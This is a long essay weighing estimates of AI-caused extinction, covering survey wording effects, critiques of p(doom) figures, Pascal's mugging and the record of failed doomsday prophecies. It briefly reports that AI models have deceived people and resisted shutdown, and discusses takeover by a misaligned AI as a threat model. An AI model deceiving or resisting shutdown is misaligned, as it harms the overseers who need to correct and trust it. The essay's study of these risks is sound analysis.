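The wording of a question can change the answer even when it should not. In 2023 Grace's team randomly gave each researcher one of three versions, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. One asked for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, and another asked for the chance of this within 100 years. The third counted only cases in which people had failed to control the AI. The median was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third. The third figure should be no higher than the first, because it covers only some of the same outcomes.

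Naming a cause seems to make a disaster easier to imagine. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same mistake among professional forecasters. Those who considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations gave it a higher probability than others gave to a break for any reason.

The effect was much larger in another experiment, in which some respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (one in 300,000), and then gave the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. A change of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

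Grace doubts that the researchers' real estimate is so far below their stated 5%. Someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. She also says she knows of only one time the effect has been observed. The lightning example may also have pulled answers down, so the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to what people believe. But if a change of format can move an answer that far, many respondents had no settled probability in mind.

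Grace has a better defence against the charge that worried researchers skewed the survey by answering more often. Only 15% of those her team contacted took part in 2023, but the invitation didn't mention risk. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. Committed worriers therefore probably didn't produce the result, but it is less impressive as expert opinion because it is hard to see what expertise added.

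AI researchers also describe their priorities differently when they aren't asked for a probability. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed thousands of written answers about what worries them and found that most of the concerns were more immediate and social than extinction. Someone can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about things that are happening now, so the two surveys are consistent, but together they make it misleading to describe the field as preoccupied with doom.

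### The case against the numbers

The odds of a plane crash can be estimated from a century of records, but no such record exists for AI doom. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, therefore calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that combining many baseless numbers only produces another. The essay quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches about AI extinction better than anyone else's. Pinker has also made this point, in an interview that Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced by asking where such "precise-sounding estimates" come from.

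Some of the people who give the estimates agree. Hinton told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In 2023 he put it at 10% to 50%, and he now says 10% to 20%, although AI has improved greatly since then.

The missing record doesn't by itself make estimates of doom meaningless. There is no record of the 2028 Republican primaries either, but forecasters can still do better than chance at predicting who will win. Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific complaint is partly right. Someone who has studied how training changes a model's goals knows something relevant to the second step of the doom argument, but there is no tested method for using that knowledge to choose between a probability of 10% and one of 2%.

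A number can also make a guess sound like a measurement. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that people hear "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, and take it for an expert estimate, as if it came from an epidemiologist who had studied earlier outbreaks. Gold also objects that Hubinger only graduated in 2019, but that matters less, because Hinton has been in the field for half a century and gives a similar figure with no better method.

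People can easily misreport these numbers when they repeat them. Shendruk's essay, for example, changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which would make the annual risk more than twice as high.

Gold thinks researchers should warn people without using numbers. Christiano did this in September, when he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). This avoids false precision, but a listener can't tell whether he meant 1% or 40%. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent ran into this problem in 1951. He and his colleagues had agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia, but when he asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

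Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what people are trying to achieve with their forecasts. Some predictions are small talk, and others win attention or build a reputation. The early economic forecaster Roger Babson did well by advertising the predictions that came true. Louis XI of France, who was planning to execute his astrologer, asked the man when he would die. The astrologer saved his own life by answering that he would die three days before the king.

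Hype explains public announcements better than surveys. An AI researcher who answers Grace's survey gets a small payment and no publicity. Alexander adds that researchers outside the big AI companies are as worried as those inside them, and that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Hype is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the high numbers, though it may be why reporters repeat some of them so often.

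Harford makes a stronger criticism with a story about a maker of mainframe computers. Its planners forecast the world's demand for computing power in detail, but did not ask whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. They could have forecast demand exactly and still ruined the company. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was 10% would still not know whether to worry more about AI escaping control or about somebody using it to make a virus.

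### What the numbers are good for

Governments have to act on some view of the risk. If officials let a company train a much more powerful model, they are treating the danger as low enough to accept. AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess behind such a decision, but warns against treating the exact figures as reliable.

Officials often don't need an exact figure. If a safety rule is justified at any risk above 0.1%, they can adopt it without settling whether the risk is 2% or 20%. In Grace's 2024 survey, researchers disagreed about the danger, but 72% thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority.

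Not knowing the probability is also no reason to treat it as zero. A driver who hears an unfamiliar noise from the brakes can't put a figure on the chance of failure, but it would be equally odd to conclude that the brakes are fine or that they have a 50% chance of failing.

Researchers can test a forecaster on questions that get answered. If the events to which a person gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, that person's 10% means something, even for events that happen only once. Suppose one person gives each of 50 unrelated dangers a 10% chance, and another gives each 0.3%. The chance that none of the 50 happens is about half a percent by the first person's estimates and 86% by the second's. Distinguishing a forecaster who says 0.3% from one who says 0.01% would take about a thousand such dangers, so skeptics' very low probabilities are even harder to check than proponents' high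 ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) with this in mind. Its models can answer thousands of questions, and they also forecast smaller AI disasters, which people will be able to observe. In July 2026 an AI matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test for the first time. But success on questions that resolve fairly soon may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophes in 2050. AIRO explains that its models also look things up. They may therefore be repeating human estimates they have read, so their 6% is not independent confirmation of anyone's worry.

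We can still use forecasters' record on one question to correct their forecast on another. The institute's experts gave the great AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 5% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Their overall figure was 2%. Todd found that experts had recently underestimated AI progress, and if these experts are still doing so, their overall figure should be closer to 5%. Anyone can check whether the experts underestimated progress, but that doesn't show whether 5% is the right figure if progress is rapid.

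Narayanan accepts some forecasting. He is one of Murphy's co-authors on the expert panel's paper, in which they complain that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". He can consistently want forecasts of how much electricity AI will use by 2030 while distrusting a probability of extinction, because the electricity forecast will be scored.

### What each side can still say

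LeCun told his followers that any p(doom) is a wild guess, and added that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The second claim is also an estimate and needs as much support as Hubinger's. Shendruk similarly notes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, which counts against AI doom only if those failures are evidence about its probability.

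Skeptics who think the numbers are meaningless can still say that proponents haven't shown that doom is likely, but they must give up the mugging objection. Harford avoids the problem by asking only whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about AI.

Proponents can cite a survey in which over half of researchers put the chance of doom at 10% or more to disprove the claim that hardly anyone in the field is worried, which is one of Grace's reasons for running it. The survey does not show that the chance of doom is 10%. An estimate only shows how convincing the person giving it finds the argument, so somebody who doubts that a misaligned AI could defeat humanity will learn nothing about that from Hinton's gut feeling. To persuade such a person, proponents need evidence about the steps of the argument.

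### Whether the low estimates are Pascalian

The mugging objection would still hold if the more cautious estimates were tiny. The table compares some of the lowest estimates with Lewis's threshold of one in a million.

| Estimate | Figure | Compared with one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3,800 times as high |
| Expert panel, a tenth of humanity killed by 2030 if progress is slow | 0.08% | 800 times as high |
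| AIRO, a tenth of humanity killed within 12 months | 0.01% | 100 times as high |
| LeCun, "doom" | Less than 0.01% | At most 100 times as high |
| Claire, the most confident skeptic described in the 2023 study | One in a billion | A thousand times lower |

The panel and AIRO estimated the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity, which is more likely than extinction. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters thought extinction from AI was four to six times less likely than a catastrophe of that size. Dividing the panel's and AIRO's figures by six still leaves them well above one in a million. The figures also leave out the chance that an AI takes permanent control without killing many people, which counts as doom too.

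AIRO's 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths is equivalent to 80,000 expected deaths in the coming year, about twice as many as die on American roads annually. A government could reasonably decide that a particular measure would reduce this danger too little to be worth its cost, but not that the danger is comparable to the stranger's promise of magic in Pascal's mugging.

Only Claire's estimate is almost low enough to make the argument a Pascal's mugging, and it is still ten times the one in ten billion that Lewis considers Pascalian. Anyone whose estimate is as low as Claire's has to be extremely sure that at least one step of the doom argument fails.

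## Whether past failed doomsdays count against AI doom

Some skeptics base that certainty on history and don't say which step of the argument fails. They argue that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, so the people predicting it now are probably wrong too. This version of the religion objection is easier to test because it depends on how often such predictions come true rather than what inspired them.

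### The record

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them religious. In 1524 about 20,000 Londoners moved to higher ground because astrologers had forecast a flood for 1 February. When no flood came, the astrologers recalculated and changed the date to 1624. The mathematician Michael Stifel calculated that Judgement Day would begin at eight in the morning on 19 October 1533. The American radio preacher Harold Camping named six dates between 1994 and 2011.

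Secular predictions of doom began to frighten the public much later. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) dates this fear from the end of the First World War. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that industry would collapse when the coal ran out, but hardly anyone else did. After 1918 many writers and politicians feared that the next war would destroy civilization. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that it would, and that aircraft would do most of the damage.

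| Prediction | What it said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley Baldwin, 1932 | The next war will wipe out European civilization | The war killed about 7% of Europeans, and civilization survived |
| Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | If past growth continues, the world's population will become infinite on 13 November 2026 | Population followed the curve until about 1993 and then fell behind. It is now a little over 8 billion |
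| Paul and Anne Ehrlich, *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Hundreds of millions of people will starve in the 1970s whatever anyone does, and the world's death rate will rise | There were regional famines but no global one. The death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | If trends continue unchanged, growth will reach its limits within 100 years, and population and industry will probably then fall suddenly | The 100 years end in 2072 |

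The Ehrlichs' forecast failed most clearly. Paul Ehrlich estimated in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, but those deaths were spread over four decades, during which food per person rose. He had also said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. The economist Julian Simon offered him a bet on the price of raw materials instead. Ehrlich chose five metals in 1980, and ten years later all five were cheaper after inflation.

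*The Limits to Growth* calculated that known oil reserves would last 20 years if consumption kept growing, and 50 years if there were five times as much oil. People often remember the first figure as a prediction that oil would run out by 1992. The book's main conclusion came from a computer model of the whole world economy, and it is too early to test. In 2020 Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, found that the data so far broadly fitted the model, which pointed to a decline from about 2040. That is weak support for a collapse, since people who expected growth to continue would also have predicted most of the growth up to 2020.

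Warnings about nuclear war don't belong on a list of failed doomsdays, because the war they describe hasn't happened. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described bombs that could cover the Earth in long-lasting radiation, and in the 1980s other scientists calculated that soot from burning cities could block out the sun for years. Landau-Taylor argues that smoke from real fires has not behaved as the soot models predicted, which counts against the models if he is right.

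### After 200 failures

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record like this into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

With no successes in 200 trials, the next prediction has a chance of 1 ÷ 202, or about 0.5%.

The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Each failure then makes the high rates less likely. But with no trials, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, so the first person to hear a prophecy of doom should have given it a 50% chance of coming true. Anyone who finds that absurd should start with a lower probability, and their final estimate will then be below 0.5%.

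The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Camping's six dates were hardly six separate tests, and many other prophets based their calculations on the same few books of the Bible. If the 200 predictions amount to only 20 independent ones, the rule gives 4.5%. If the list leaves out most of the prophets in history and the true number of predictions is 2,000, it gives 0.05%.

Even 0.5% is slightly higher than the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament. A 0.5% risk is also far too high for a Pascal's mugging, so a skeptic who uses this calculation can't also make that objection.

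Laplace used the rule to calculate the chance that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the chance was far greater for someone who understood why the sun rises. The rule is for people who know only the count. Suppose someone starts with a 0.5% estimate of doom, then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to about 9%. The failed prophecies can make a low starting estimate reasonable, but they can't show that the later evidence is weak.

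### Nobody could have recorded a success

A correct prediction of human extinction could never appear on a list of past doomsday predictions, because nobody would be left to add it. Anyone who looks back at predictions of extinction will therefore find that they all failed, however dangerous the past was.

*Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied the same reasoning to natural disasters. Nobody would be alive to find evidence of an asteroid impact that killed everything, so the geological record may make such impacts look rarer than they are. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases, correcting for this shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves millions of years. He is more worried that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off.

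Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record isn't biased in this way. The case for his view is that survival is itself evidence. Suppose all 200 prophecies had been about extinction. If each had a 5% chance of coming true, humanity's chance of surviving them all was about 1 in 28,000. If each had a 0.1% chance, humanity's chance of survival was 82%. People alive afterwards would have good reason to think each prophecy's chance of coming true was closer to 0.1%.

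The other side replies that nobody would be alive to observe a doomsday that had happened. The philosopher John Leslie answered this with the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but would be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose. Leslie's answer is convincing, so skeptics may treat humanity's survival as evidence that the dangers it has lived through were not very great.

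However, nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so it is not one of those dangers. Surviving all the dates on the list shows that floods, comets and wars are less deadly than some prophets thought, but we can learn very little from it about superintelligence, whichever side is right about whether survival counts as evidence.

The selection effect doesn't excuse most of the failed prophets, because their disasters would have left witnesses. Camping expected about 3% of humanity to rise to heaven amid earthquakes on 21 May 2011, five months before the world ended, so the other 97% would have seen it happen. Survivors would also have recorded the London flood and the Ehrlichs' famines. If calculating dates from scripture worked even occasionally, the list should include some successes, but it has none. This is good evidence against the method, but proponents of AI doom don't use that method.

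Their warnings about lesser problems have been more accurate, since AI models have deceived people and resisted being shut down. But those warnings didn't include an estimate of how many people such behaviour would kill, and someone can predict a danger correctly and still be wrong about how much harm it will do. Baldwin correctly predicted another war in which aircraft would bomb cities, but he was wrong about the end of civilization.

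### What to compare AI with

In 2024 Scott Alexander wrote about a much cruder argument from past mistakes, which he kept seeing in different forms. The latest was a Twitter thread arguing that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and it had turned out to be safe. Alexander replied that people had also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. A false alarm is evidence about AI only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had shown this.

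He added that a past scare picked at random would be slight evidence, but one picked because it supports the speaker's view is almost no evidence. He admitted that he had enjoyed an equally weak argument from his own side. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but this shows only that one expert was once wrong about one technology. Alexander also noted that the fear of coffee had not been entirely silly, since kings thought that coffee houses bred revolutions and people did organise revolutions in them.

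A list of 200 predictions is much better evidence than a story about coffee, but anyone who uses it still has to explain why AI doom belongs on it. Forecasters call the set of past cases they use to judge a new one its reference class. Predicting from a reference class can work very well. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they usually finished similar work one day before the deadline, so they would have predicted better by relying on that experience and ignoring their plans.

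On LessWrong, a user called taw applied the method to superintelligence and gave it a very low probability, because beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, had a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky replied that the method works for essays because each one is much like the last. He said he could put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, after which very little stayed the same. The economist Robin Hanson preferred to compare it with the arrival of farming and industry, after which economies grew much faster. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's example with a different one.

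Another reader objected to taw's figure of zero, pointing out that the Industrial Revolution had brought a new world. Every case in the class is a failure only if the class leaves out the transformations that happened.

| Compare AI doom with | The record | What the comparison takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of the end | More than 200 failures | The evidence for AI doom is no better than calculations from scripture |
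| Warnings from a technology's own makers | Mixed, with some real dangers but no extinctions | The makers of AI understand its dangers about as well as earlier makers understood theirs |
| Species that met a more capable one | Many died out, though dogs and rats have done well | AI will pursue its own goals, and people will be unable to stop it |

Past warnings from a technology's own makers seem the fairest comparison, since Hinton and Bengio helped invent modern AI. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria, and such bacteria now kill more than a million people a year. In 1975 the biologists who had learned to splice genes agreed on strict precautions because they feared creating new diseases, but the outbreaks never came. Several of the scientists who built the atomic bomb expected a nuclear war within their lifetimes,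 which didn't happen. Three cases that weren't picked at random are weak evidence, but they suggest that makers' fears deserve attention and that the worst of them often don't come true.

Toby Ord favours the comparison with other species. In the scenarios that *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* takes from his work, people lose control of their future to a cleverer AI and end up in the position of any other animal. The moa, a giant flightless bird, died out within about two centuries of people reaching New Zealand. Unlike the moa, though, we design the newcomer, choose how to train it and can test it on a small scale first. Skeptics think these differences will save us, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they won't be enough. The comparison can't settle this disagreement, which is the same one people have over the second and fourth steps of the doom argument.

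The comparison with prophets has the same problem. It is fair if the case for AI doom is as poor as theirs, but the only way to find out is to examine that case.

A person who is unsure which comparison is right can give some weight to each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doom has a 0.5% chance if it is like the prophecies and a 50% chance if AI is like a more capable species. Someone who thinks the second comparison is 10% likely to be the right one gets

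0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.5%

If historians then found another 1,800 failed prophecies, the 0.5% would fall to 0.05%, but the total would fall only to about 5%. If the person instead became 99% sure that AI is not like a more capable species, the total would fall to 1%. Almost all of the estimate comes from what the person believes about AI, so more failed prophecies would barely change it.

### The comparison with climate change

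Recht puts AI doom in a more recent tradition. He thinks the Ehrlichs, *The Limits to Growth*, climate activists and AI doom forecasters have all essentially extended an exponential curve until everyone dies. Von Foerster's forecast, whose date passed three weeks ago, assumed growth even faster than exponential. In his equation the growth rate rises with the population, so the total becomes infinite on a particular day. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, just as *The Population Bomb* appeared, and has since fallen by about half.

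Trends of this kind sometimes change course just as people become alarmed, but carbon dioxide in the air kept rising, and the temperature rose with it. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* cites a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All 17 correctly projected warming, and ten got the rate about right. Meanwhile, as Landau-Taylor points out in Palladium, activists and journalists were predicting that the sea would submerge coastal cities by dates that have now passed. These failed predictions were not evidence against the scientists' models, and it would be equally unfair to judge the case for AI doom by its most excitable supporters.

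Landau-Taylor replies that careful experts lend their authority to the vivid versions, and in doing so move from "this could happen in principle" to "this will happen soon" without an argument for the second claim. Yudkowsky avoids giving a date, and *AI 2027* added a note saying that 2027 was only its most likely year for human-level AI. Landau-Taylor sees such caveats as a way of never being publicly wrong. He still accepts that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits, and asks readers to hold out for an argument that covers every step.

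*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* concludes that climate scientists have earned more trust than people who predict an AI apocalypse, partly because AI researchers have so often promised too much. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, cost $850 million and ended in disappointment in 1992. This part of the argument is weaker now, because most recent forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

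Climate scientists still have a great advantage over AI forecasters, because for half a century they have forecast the temperature, which causes the damage, and then measured it. AI forecasters have a fair record of predicting how capable AI will be, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting how well people will be able to control it. Climate scientists also assume that the processes they have already observed will continue, while many proponents of the doom argument expect a sharp break.

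### Warnings that people heeded

Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. Landau-Taylor includes smog, filthy rivers, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer among the problems that were supposed to ruin the world and didn't. He writes that the normal operation of industry was "perfectly able to solve these problems", but by his own account, most wealthy countries made companies install the cleaner technology in the 1970s. Governments would have had much less reason to require it without the warnings, so these cases shouldn't count as false alarms.

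Anyone whose prediction has failed can make the excuse that the warning prevented the disaster, and the Ehrlichs have said that their book led people to act. But a warning deserves credit only if it identified a cause and people then removed that cause. The warning about the ozone layer meets this standard, because the layer began to recover after governments banned the gases that were damaging it.

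Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* does not deserve credit for averting the famines it predicted. Its opening lines said that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so by its own account nobody could have prevented the famines. More than twenty years before the book came out, plant breeders had also begun work on the high-yielding wheat that helped to feed India. Ehrlich doubted that India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, and he praised a plan to stop sending food to countries that seemed beyond help, including India. False alarms can therefore do great harm when governments believe them. Proponents of a halt to AI research should keep this in mind, since a halt would also delay any medicines that AI might have helped to discover.

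Other cases are harder to classify. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits and might have failed on 1 January. Very little went wrong, which could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was small. One way to tell is to look at those who did nothing. One reader of Alexander's essay on false alarms had estimated that about half of small businesses made no preparations. This reader expected serious damage and was surprised when there was almost none. Another reader suggested that these businesses may have been protected because they used standard software, which the manufacturers had already repaired.

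AI could produce a case like this on a much larger scale. If governments sign the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, and everyone is still alive in 2100, skeptics could add *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to the list of failed prophecies, while proponents could compare it to the warning about the ozone layer. There would be no country that ignored the treaty to compare against, because the book argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone.

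The remaining evidence would have to come from weaker AIs. If researchers learned to give them the intended goals, and the methods kept working as the AIs became more capable, the treaty would look like a response to a false alarm. The treaty would look more like the ban on gases that were destroying the ozone layer if each new generation of AIs found ways around the methods that had worked on the last.
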